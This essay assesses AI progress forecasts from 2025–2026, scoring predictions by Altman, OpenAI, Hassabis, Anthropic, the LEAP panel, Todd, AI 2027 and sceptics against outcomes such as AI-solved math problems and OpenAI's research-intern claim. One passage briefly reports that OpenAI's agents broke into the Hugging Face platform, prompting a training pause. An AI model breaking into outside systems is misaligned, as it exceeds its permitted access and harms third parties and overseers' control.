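Anthropic's date looks most plausible if AI keeps accelerating its own development. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, which put the acceleration five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. If everything else in the scenario also happened five months early, the point that Greenblatt placed in September 2027 would come in April, within his definition of "early 2027".

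When the same group updated its model with only the 1.7 speedup, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. A company would choose automated researchers at that level over the best human team working without AI. But in August, even the most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup this large by November. The group concluded that the model had been wrong, so its February date deserves little weight. Simpler methods gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

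Other measures were far behind the AI 2027 scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on numerical measures was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which Lifland and Kokotajlo revised to about 75% in July. Greenblatt's checkpoints required nearly 160% of the scenario's pace, more than twice the pace observed.

The prediction is more likely to fail if progress in AI research doesn't carry over quickly to other fields. Tadepalli argues that METR's findings concern only the automation of AI research, and that AI may need data from other fields before it can match the experts in them. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thought AI would automate AI research much sooner than he had previously expected, but that a shortage of computing power could still slow what followed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, put the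 chance of even a superhuman AI researcher at under 50% for the whole of 2027. A deliberate slowdown by companies or governments would also make the prediction fail, without showing that Anthropic had misjudged what was technically possible.

Graders could also disagree. By July, AI might be able to run AI research but not do most office jobs or most remote scientific work. Greenblatt's rule would then not count the prediction as clearly false, since AI could automate one of the three kinds of work, but Amodei's definition would not count it as true, because it requires AI to excel in most fields. If Anthropic had such a model but had not released it, people outside the company might not know that AI could run AI research.

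Greenblatt doesn't seem to have published a new probability for early 2027. In 2025 he wrote that he would raise it to perhaps 15% if engineers were about three times faster by June 2026 and AI was usually completing multi-week tasks. Lifland and colleagues expect faster progress, giving a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. That is somewhat more demanding than powerful AI, and the deadline is six months later than Greenblatt's. Spread evenly over time, those odds imply a 21% to 44% chance by 1 July 2027. The chance should be lower than that, because the group expects AI to take over AI research before it can do all white-collar work.

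## How did predictions about discovery and automated research turn out?

Anthropic's prediction about powerful AI is still open, but several narrower predictions about AI in research have reached their deadlines. Altman was right that AI would come up with new ideas in 2026, and AI achieved much more in mathematics that year than OpenAI had expected of it. OpenAI also said it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026, although it judged the result itself. Hassabis hoped that a company he leads would have AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of 2025, but it did not.

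### Novel insights in 2026

In his June 2025 blog post *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman named a milestone for each of three years. He wrote that 2025 "has seen the arrival of agents that can do real cognitive work", that 2026 "will likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights", and that 2027 "may see" robots doing tasks in the real world. His wording grows more cautious with each year, which is usually appropriate in a forecast. By saying that agents had arrived, he was also partly declaring his own January suggestion about them a success, with half of 2025 still to go.

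Two results in mathematics are most relevant to the 2026 claim. In May, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart when *n* points are placed on a plane. Erdős thought this number could grow only very slightly faster than *n*. OpenAI (2026) reported that the model had found arrangements where the number grows like a higher power of *n*, and Will Sawin of Princeton refined the result to put that power at 1.014 or more.

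In September, about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. They proved that solutions to the equations for fluid flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speeds, under a smooth outside force. The proof took the agents 88 hours, and another OpenAI model then spent 17 hours writing and checking a version of it in the proof-checking language Lean.

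Whether a proof contains a "novel insight" is a matter of judgement, and the mathematicians who studied the unit distance proof are best placed to make it. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) presents a shorter version that a group of them wrote and verified. The model had used tools from algebraic number theory, a field that seemed to have little to do with distances between points. Specialists already knew the tools but were surprised that they applied. Arul Shankar, a number theorist, said the proof showed that AI models could have "original ingenious ideas". Thomas Bloom, another mathematician, asked whether it had taught people something new about the problem and answered with "a moderated yes". OpenAI chose which of these comments to include in its announcement, but the mathematicians did not rely on the company to verify the proof.

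People still chose the problem, since OpenAI tested the model on a collection of Erdős's questions. The model found an answer but didn't come up with a question worth asking, which Altman's prediction, as worded, didn't require.

The Navier–Stokes result is less clear evidence of insight, because the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work. The dispute doesn't affect Altman's score, because the unit distance proof is enough to make his claim true.

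In May 2025, a month before Altman's post, Google DeepMind announced that its AlphaEvolve system had found a way to multiply certain small grids of numbers in fewer steps than any known method. If "novel insight" is defined loosely enough to include that, Altman predicted something that had already happened. His claim is a forecast only if he meant something more, such as an idea that experts in the field would find important and surprising. The unit distance proof also meets that stricter test.

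Altman's claim is therefore a hit, with a Brier score of 0.06 if "likely" meant 75%. His timing was also good. The proof came a little over 11 months after he wrote, when the middle of 2026 had been nearly 13 months away, so the slip factor is about 0.9.

### OpenAI's "very small discoveries"

Later in 2025, Altman and OpenAI made similar predictions with more modest wording. Altman posted one on X in late October, and OpenAI published one in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) on 6 November.

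| Made in | Source | For 2026 | For 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Altman, on his blog | "will likely see" systems with "novel insights" | No prediction |
| October 2025 | Altman, on X | OpenAI's systems "may be able to make small new discoveries" | "we could be looking at big ones" |
| November 2025 | OpenAI | AI "capable of making very small discoveries" | "pretty confident" of "more significant discoveries", in 2028 "and beyond" |

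Between October and November, OpenAI became more confident but promised less. The "may" disappeared from the prediction for 2026, while "small" became "very small".

Six and a half months after the November post, an OpenAI model settled a question that mathematicians had worked on for almost 80 years. OpenAI called this a "breakthrough" and said it was the first time AI had independently solved a prominent open problem central to a field of mathematics. This was clearly more than a very small discovery. The Navier–Stokes solution followed in September.

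The start of 2028 was about 26 months away when OpenAI wrote, so the slip factors for a "more significant" discovery are far below 1:

| Result | Wait after 6 November 2025 | Slip factor |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture | 6.5 months | 0.25 |
| Navier–Stokes problem | 10 months | About 0.4 |

A count of hits and misses would not show this error. AI that can make a large discovery can presumably make a small one, so the prediction for 2026 came true. The prediction for 2028 didn't rule out an earlier date, so it isn't false either. But someone who used the post to plan for 2026 would have been badly prepared. A reader who took it to mean that a significant discovery in 2026 had only a 10% chance would get a log score of −3.3 bits, the same as for giving a 90% chance to something that then doesn't happen.

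OpenAI didn't limit its prediction to laboratory science, and mathematics was the most obvious place to expect early success, since AI had already reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI could reply that it was writing about science as a whole and that mathematics is a special case, because its problems are precise and other people or a computer can check each step of a proof. A discovery in medicine or materials science usually needs laboratory work, which AI can't speed up as much. On that reading, the date of 2028 might still turn out to be about right.

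OpenAI underestimated what its own models would do about half a year later, even though it knew more than almost anyone about its unreleased models. It wrote that its dates reflected what its "research progress appears to indicate", and it described AI as closer to "80% of the way to an AI researcher than 20%". Company leaders can evidently be too cautious even when they have private information.

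Some of the AI-written mathematics of 2026 was wrong. OpenAI released a large set of results from an internal model on 6 October. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), and revised 14 others. Anyone counting announced discoveries would therefore have to wait for people or proof checkers to confirm them. The unit distance and Navier–Stokes proofs have both passed such checks.

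### The automated research intern

OpenAI's other prediction for 2026, which Altman announced in an October 2025 livestream, was about AI doing research inside the company. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'* quotes him as saying the company thought it "plausible" that it would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. On X he called these "internal goals" and wrote, "We may totally fail at this goal". He also said the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing.

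"Intern-level" is vague, because interns differ greatly and nobody had said what the AI intern must be able to do. By March 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was describing an intern that could do tasks that would take a person a few days, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*. He said that in a weekend AI could already finish experiments that used to take him a week of coding, but he would not let it "take the reins and design the whole thing".

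On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements". It defined the intern as AI that can do "well-defined research tasks" while people direct it, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That matches Pachocki's description from six months earlier, so OpenAI did not switch to an easier standard at the last moment. The definition does not mention the hundreds of thousands of GPUs.

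Much of the published evidence concerned how heavily researchers used agents. By mid-August the research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, counting eight hours as a workday. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. These figures measure activity rather than results, so eight hours spent on a failed experiment count as much as eight hours spent on a successful one.

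Success rates are better evidence. OpenAI estimated them from a random 2% of conversations from January to July 2026, according to a LessWrong discussion of *Research acceleration*. An AI classifier judged whether the agent had done what the researcher asked. OpenAI sorted the tasks by how long it estimated a person would need and left out those with an uncertain outcome, which can distort the success rate. If 40 of 100 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20 are uncertain, the reported rate is 50%, but the real one could be from 40% to 60%.

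OpenAI found that success rates had generally risen, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, incorrectly described these as tasks that took agents four to eight hours. The time a person would need is a better measure of difficulty, since an agent may work much faster or slower than a person.

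### What the November figures add

In November, OpenAI published rates for tasks that agents finished with no human help, using a revised method. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported these figures:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Neither group covers tasks lasting "a few days", the hardest part of OpenAI's definition. A rough extrapolation is possible. Doubling the length of a task cut October's success rate from 46% to 35%, or by about a quarter. Three eight-hour days is two more doublings from the middle of the longer group, so if the pattern continued, agents would finish about one in five such tasks unaided:

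0.35 × (0.35 ÷ 0.46)² ≈ 0.20

The true rate could be quite different, because researchers may give agents only the long tasks they expect them to manage. The definition also allows human direction, so an agent that needs a correction or two can still qualify.

The improvement since March may not all come from better models. OpenAI warned that researchers might have changed which tasks they gave to agents. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models and serve them to users. If researchers gave agents only these two kinds of work and raised the share of monitoring from 10% to 40%, the overall success rate would rise from about 30% to 47% without any improvement in the agents. But if researchers began delegating harder tasks as they came to trust the agents, the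 figures would understate how much the agents had improved.

OpenAI probably met its goal under a lenient reading of its definition. The word "can" requires only that the system sometimes completes multi-day tasks, and the definition allows human direction. On a stricter reading, the intern would have to complete most of the multi-day tasks people gave it, and OpenAI has not shown that.

### When a company grades itself

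Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had set the goal, defined it, taken the measurements and published the assessment. This can affect the verdict even if nobody is dishonest, because a company that wants to succeed can settle each unclear point in its own favour, and outsiders can't see what the result would have been under other choices.

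The definition gives no pass mark, so the verdict depends on a number that OpenAI never stated. If an intern had to finish a quarter of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided, OpenAI's agents failed in March and passed in October, but if it had to finish half, they failed in both months. An outside evaluator could have chosen the pass mark before seeing the results, and tested the agents on a fixed set of tasks so that changes in delegation would not affect the result.

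OpenAI's openness counts in its favour. It announced the deadline 11 months ahead and admitted that it might fail. It also published results that made its agents look unreliable, including the 25% success rate on serving code, and argued that governments should require AI companies to track their progress in automating research. Outsiders can question its verdict only because it released so much. Still, a prediction that OpenAI itself scored as correct deserves less weight than one scored by someone else.

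OpenAI's goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028 remains open. Kahn describes this as a system that would set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. Such planning was still a minimal part of what agents produced at OpenAI in August 2026. The Rundown AI reported that researchers in the company's November interviews criticised the agents' judgement and complained of "AI slop". They said the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. OpenAI has not yet said what success rate, on which tasks, would make the system count as a researcher, and it has more than a year left to do so.

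### Drug trials, and the difference between a forecast, a goal and a hope

Hassabis's prediction was about drug research, which depends on much more than software. He runs both Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, a sister company that uses AI to design drugs. In January 2025 he said he hoped Isomorphic would have AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of that year. No trial had begun by then, and in January 2026 he moved the date to the end of 2026. If the first trial begins then, the slip factor will be about 2.

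Other companies had begun trials of AI-designed drugs before 2025, so Isomorphic's delay doesn't mean that AI can't design drugs worth testing. Before a company can give a new drug to people, it has to choose a candidate, test its safety in the laboratory and in animals, and get permission from a regulator. AI can shorten the search for a candidate, but most of the later steps still take months. A mathematical proof has no comparable waiting period, which may help explain why discoveries in mathematics came early while Isomorphic's trials came late.

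Hassabis expressed a hope, so it would be unfair to score him as if he had said the trials were certain. Three kinds of statement are easy to confuse here:

- A forecast is what the speaker believes will happen. Altman's "will likely see" is one, and a grader can score it if the speaker gives a probability or the grader assumes one.
- A goal is what the speaker intends to achieve. A company can sensibly set a goal that it has only a 30% chance of reaching, because trying may be worthwhile even if it fails. OpenAI's research intern was a goal.
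- A hope is what the speaker would like to happen. It implies that the event is possible, but little about how likely it is.

A single sentence can be more than one of these. When the head of a company gives a date for its own product, listeners reasonably assume he thinks the date is achievable. Hassabis's remark was therefore at least a weak forecast, and it was too optimistic. The miss would have a Brier score of 0.36 if he privately thought the chance was 60%, but only 0.09 if he thought it was 30%.

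The same reasoning limits the credit Altman gets for the intern prediction. He called the goal "plausible" and said that OpenAI might totally fail. If that meant a 50% chance, his Brier score is 0.25 even if the goal counts as fully met. The score doesn't reflect how impressive OpenAI's work may have been.

Unlike the weather forecasters Brier studied, company leaders can also help bring about what they predict. OpenAI, for example, put its agents to work on every open Millennium Prize problem. The agents produced about 300 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that models generate), which the programmer Simon Willison calculated would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. About 130 billion of those went into solving Navier–Stokes. An outsider forecasting whether AI would solve such a problem in 2026 would have had to guess whether any company would spend that much trying.

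This influence makes a hit on a company's own goal weaker evidence of foresight, because the hit may reflect money and effort. A company can also make its own prediction fail. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks while it improved security. It continued other research and still announced the intern on time. A longer pause could push the automated researcher past March 2028, and Pachocki has said he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become commonplace. A grader would then have to record a miss, even though it would be weak evidence that OpenAI had misjudged the technology.

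## Did outside forecasters do better than company leaders?

Several company leaders expected AI to arrive sooner than it did, but most outside forecasters made larger errors in the opposite direction. They greatly underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks and in mathematics, and they also underestimated revenue. They were right that AI would have no large effect on the economy by 2026. No one has surveyed both groups with the same questions, so any ranking of them is uncertain.

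### Benjamin Todd's ranking

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. He concluded that the general public and superforecasters (generalists with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) had underestimated progress most, and that AI experts had done better but still underestimated it. He found that company leaders were mostly the only ones who were too optimistic, and only slightly. He thought that anyone who took a leader's "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

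Several of his figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a forecasting survey that he joined in August 2025.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026; most of the panel: lower | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026; average expert, superforecaster and member of the public: well below that | 53% by the end of 2025 |
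| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks that people do with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (the current rate over a full year) | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

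The error on FrontierMath was the largest. Todd also forecast a score of 97% in 2030, and AI came within three points of that more than three years early. This took about 13 months after his forecast, and he had allowed at least 53 months, so the slip factor is no more than about 0.25. That is proportionally as large an error as when something takes four times as long as forecast. Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel, so the typical panellist was even further off.

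He gives two reasons for his mistakes. He couldn't tell in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. On a steady trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings, but someone who thinks in percentage points will expect the second rise to stop at 12%.

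The figures on AI-assisted work are weaker evidence of underestimation than they look. LEAP's organisers told panellists that AI was assisting 2% of US work hours, but later research put the figure for November 2024 at about 4.1%. A panellist who forecast 4% for the end of 2025 was therefore expecting the share to double. If the outcome of 5.7% uses the revised method, the share grew by about 40%, so the panellist overestimated growth and the forecast was too low because the starting figure was too low.

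Todd's rule for company leaders amounts to a slip factor of between 1 and 3. That range fits the prediction about agents that run errands, and it just about fits Amodei's prediction about code, if he meant six months. It doesn't fit OpenAI's prediction of significant discoveries in 2028, which came true far too early, or Musk's prediction of a million robotaxis, which is already far too late. Musk's first date for AI smarter than any human is still within the range, but it could end up well outside it.

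Whether leaders were wrong by "only a little" depends on how the error is measured. Something predicted to take six months that took 18 was a year late, which is small compared with an error of more than three years on FrontierMath. But a business that hired or fired people based on the six-month date would have had to wait three times as long as it planned.

Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics accused him of believing company hype. His ranking partly vindicates him, but he is open about his own misses. He counts three of five formal forecasts as within his range and two as much too slow. If his ranges were the kind LEAP collects, which should contain the outcome half the time, three out of five is about what a well-calibrated forecaster would get.

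### What the LEAP panel expected

The Forecasting Research Institute started LEAP in June 2025 to collect monthly forecasts with precise definitions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 experts as leading computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and industry professionals, including technical staff at frontier AI companies. The institute also surveys the public and 60 superforecasters. According to its *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, it recruited some of the superforecasters from the top 2% of a tournament funded by the US intelligence agencies, and others from people who had done very well in the open contests of the company Good Judgment.

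For most numerical questions, panellists give a low, a middle and a high estimate. They see a 25% chance that the outcome will fall below the low estimate and a 25% chance that it will fall above the high one. They also explain their reasoning in writing. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, so these forecasts are more careful than answers to an opinion poll.

In the first surveys, the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of experts expected a score of 90% or more by then. AI passed all these marks by September 2026.

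Murphy and colleagues noted that AI company leaders were predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, and that most of the panel rejected such early dates. But the panel's industry members and its other experts differed only slightly on identical questions, so working in the industry was evidently not enough to make people forecast much faster progress. Murphy and colleagues did not report results for company leaders, who may see things differently from their staff.

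One of LEAP's best-known early results was easy to misread as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. The organisers described slow, moderate and rapid progress, and asked experts what share of the panel would choose each description in 2030. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. Someone who is almost sure that progress will be moderate might still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid. After readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* pointed out the problem, the institute revised both the post and the report.

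Few of LEAP's questions have been settled, since many are about 2030 or 2040, so for now the changes in the panel's forecasts are more informative. In spring 2026 the organisers repeated a question from the previous summer about AI's impact by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of people who responded both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average started lower and rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average hardly changed.

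By 2026, superforecasters expected faster AI progress than experts did on some questions. Asked when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time, the median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert said 2030. The median date for AGI was 2047 among superforecasters and 2050 among experts. Todd's ranking of the two groups therefore fits forecasts from 2025 better than those from 2026.

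The panel's median date for AGI, 2050, is conditional on most panellists agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. Because that leaves a 20% chance that they won't agree by then, the date by which the typical expert thinks AGI is more likely than not must be later, about 2057 on the panel's published figures.

Even the updated forecasts soon looked too low. At the start of the spring survey, the longest software task that AI could complete 80% of the time was about an hour and a half. Experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was already above the public's forecast for the end of the year.

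Superforecasters had underestimated AI progress before. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a large tournament on threats to humanity that included questions about AI benchmarks. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts had given probabilities of 21% to 44% to the benchmark results that occurred, while superforecasters had given only 7% to 20%. That puts the experts more than one bit ahead on the log score for a typical question. Across all the short-term questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, so superforecasters seem to have had a particular problem with AI.

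### A Millennium problem, about 28 years early

The most extreme underestimate was in mathematics. In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at top conferences when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. According to Todd, their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, 21 months after the survey, which gives a slip factor of about 0.06.

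LEAP's experts were more optimistic but still far too slow. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or give substantial help in solving one, by 2040. A quarter of them put it below 30%. Since the event has happened, a simple count would mark the median forecast as a success, with a Brier score of 0.16. But suppose the experts thought the event was equally likely in each of the 15 years. They would then have given it only about a 6% chance of happening within the first year or so:

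1 − 0.4^(1/15) ≈ 0.06

Todd gave the event a 7% chance of happening by December 2027, a forecast he calls "woefully off". It has a Brier score of 0.86 and a log score of −3.8 bits. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of these problems in 2025. His forecast counts as a miss, but it was much closer to the actual date than the researchers' forecast of 2054. A list of failed predictions will include his forecast but not theirs, which can't be marked as failed until 2054. Company leaders make more short-term predictions than academics do, so this kind of scoring hurts them more.

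Company leaders didn't foresee the speed of progress in mathematics either. OpenAI expected only "very small discoveries" in 2026. Todd names Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, as one of the few people who predicted such fast progress, which Schmidt did in July 2025.

### Forecasters who came close

Some outsiders were nearly right about 2025. The survey by Sage in which Ajeya Cotra had registered her predictions drew 421 forecasters, who answered identical questions with written resolution criteria. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives these results:

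| Measure | Score at the time of the survey | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
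| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters were very accurate on two of the five benchmarks, too optimistic about one and too cautious about two. They underestimated revenue by about half. Part of that error came from the starting figure, which included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024 instead of December. Epoch AI calculated that the correct starting figure was about $6.4 billion, but even tripling that would have given only $19.2 billion.

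The survey also had three yes-or-no questions about whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models. OpenAI later did so in all three cases. The median forecasts were 60%, 30% and 65%, which give an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to say much about the forecasters' skill.

Most of these forecasters had some experience in AI, and half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. They therefore started out closer to the company leaders' view than LEAP's experts did. But within this group, those who expected such machines by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than those who expected them later.

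The date of a forecast can matter as much as the forecaster. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best FrontierMath score jumped from 2% to 24%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* points out that the new score was already above the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. Comparing a company leader's forecast from January 2025 with an outsider's from early December 2024 would mostly measure who had heard about o3. The comparison would be even less fair if the leader had known about the model before its release.

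Good forecasters' predictions can also become outdated quickly. In January 2026 Cotra, who finished third out of the 421, gave an 80% chance that by the end of the year the longest software tasks AI could complete with a 50% success rate would be no more than about 40 hours long. By March she was guessing more than 100 hours.

*AI 2027*, the scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, predicted faster progress than occurred, as the company leaders did. Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of its authors, measured progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later at about 75%. These figures correspond to slip factors of about 1.5 and 1.3, which are within Todd's range for company leaders. Todd considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts.

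Individual results varied widely. The scenario forecast that scores on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's value reached $500 billion four months later than forecast. Its revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. For September 2026, the scenario forecast annualized revenue of $38 billion for its leading company, while Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

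The overall figure depends on how the graders combine such results. Lifland and Kokotajlo got 58% to 66% when they averaged by category, and a mean of 75% and a median of 84% when they treated each prediction separately. They preferred the lower figures, which make their own scenario look worse. The score for coding tasks also depends on whether it is measured against their intended forecast or the published graph, which contained an error. AI's ability to complete longer coding tasks grew at 104% of the pace in the intended forecast, but at only 66% of the pace in the graph.

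*AI 2027* also described agents more accurately than OpenAI's Kevin Weil, who had expected ChatGPT to run people's errands in 2025. In the scenario, personal-assistant agents struggle to win widespread use in mid-2025, while coding agents begin to work more like employees. *AI 2027* had an advantage, though, because it was published more than two months after OpenAI released its Operator agent.

### How the sceptics did

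Sceptics of AI have made bold predictions too. Luu, a programmer, checked the record of the most widely cited sceptic he had come across in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* He discloses that he owns shares in AI companies only through ordinary index funds and a few small early investments, and that he once failed a telephone interview at an AI lab. He had earlier reviewed the predictions of well-known futurists and found most of them wrong, so he isn't lenient towards optimists either.

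His detailed example is a talk from November 2024 in which Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that Google and Microsoft no longer knew how to grow. He argued that technology companies were pushing AI into everything out of desperation. The companies' results since then point the other way:

| Company | Revenue growth in 2025 | Revenue growth in the first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
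| Meta | 22% | 30% |
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | 15% | 23% |
| Microsoft | 17% | 18% |

Profits also grew at all three. Luu concedes that Meta could still be dying, since Zitron gave no deadline, so he also examines Zitron's reasons. Zitron's case against Meta rested on an outside company's estimate that Facebook was losing users, which Meta's own figures did not confirm. His case against Google rested on the decline of its search engine, but Google could have grown through YouTube and cloud computing even if search had stalled. *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron’s Predictions Been?*, a blog post about Luu's review, describes Luu's overall finding as one wrong prediction after another.

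That is a poor record on business, but it is weak evidence about the accuracy of forecasts of what AI can do. A sceptic who misjudged Meta's revenue could still be right that AI agents would be unreliable.

Gary Marcus predicted that no AI system would meet more than four of his ten challenges in 2025. Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* marks this forecast about ability as correct. A more lenient grader would have reached the same verdict, because even by the more generous opinions, AI met only one or two of the challenges.

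Marcus did much worse on mathematics, the field that suited AI best. He called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy", but a Millennium problem was solved 14 months after Schmidt made it. This is compatible with Marcus's success in predicting that AI would not be good at many different things. A sceptic's score depends on the questions, because AI can be extraordinary at mathematics and still fail most of a varied list.

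### Test scores and real work

Much of the evidence that outsiders underestimated AI progress comes from benchmarks, while company leaders have mostly made claims about work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that benchmarks and work are very different. He compared the length of tasks AI should be able to do, according to benchmarks, with the length of tasks agents completed inside OpenAI and Google.

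At an 80% success rate, benchmark scores suggested that OpenAI's models could manage tasks 33 times as long as they did in practice, and Google's 41 times as long. For the best model available on 1 September 2026, the benchmarks implied a task length of 26.7 hours. Naam puts that at 133 times the real figure for OpenAI and 177 times the one for Google, which implies that agents could reliably do only about 12 minutes' worth of human work at OpenAI and nine minutes' worth at Google. The ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer because they compare benchmark results and real work for the same models.

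Naam thinks the gap arises because benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while real research is messier. A request may be unclear, or depend on code that only one colleague understands. Naam also finds that real task lengths grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend or *AI 2027* implied.

He answers several objections, one of which is that some real tasks are impossible. This could matter a great deal at an 80% success rate. Suppose 15% of the tasks that researchers give to agents can't be done by anyone, because the data is missing or the idea is wrong. An agent would then need to succeed at 94% of the remaining tasks to reach 80% overall:

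0.80 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 0.94

If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, an agent would have to complete all the rest. Benchmark designers try to remove impossible tasks, but any that remain may account for some of the gap.

A 50% success rate is less sensitive to this problem. OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided in October, so the length at which they succeed half the time is probably between two and three hours. Cotra guessed that this length would be more than 100 hours for METR's kind of software task by the end of the year. The gap is still around fortyfold, although this compares a measurement with a guess. Naam's main point still holds, at least for OpenAI and Google. He had little comparable data from Anthropic, whose agents may be further ahead.

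If Naam is right, outsiders who expected slow progress were wrong about test scores but closer to the truth about work. That would also help explain why company leaders, who see their models' scores early, overestimated how soon agents would do people's jobs. But evidence besides benchmarks also counts against the outsiders, since customers paid OpenAI and Anthropic far more than most forecasters expected, and proving an important theorem is real work.

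Outsiders were right about the wider economy. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and he reports that there have been none. They deserve some credit, but the forecast was fairly safe because national economies rarely change quickly. It also doesn't clearly show that outsiders did better than company leaders, since none of the leaders' main claims with deadlines in 2025 or 2026 was about GDP or unemployment. The closest was Altman's unproven suggestion about companies' output.

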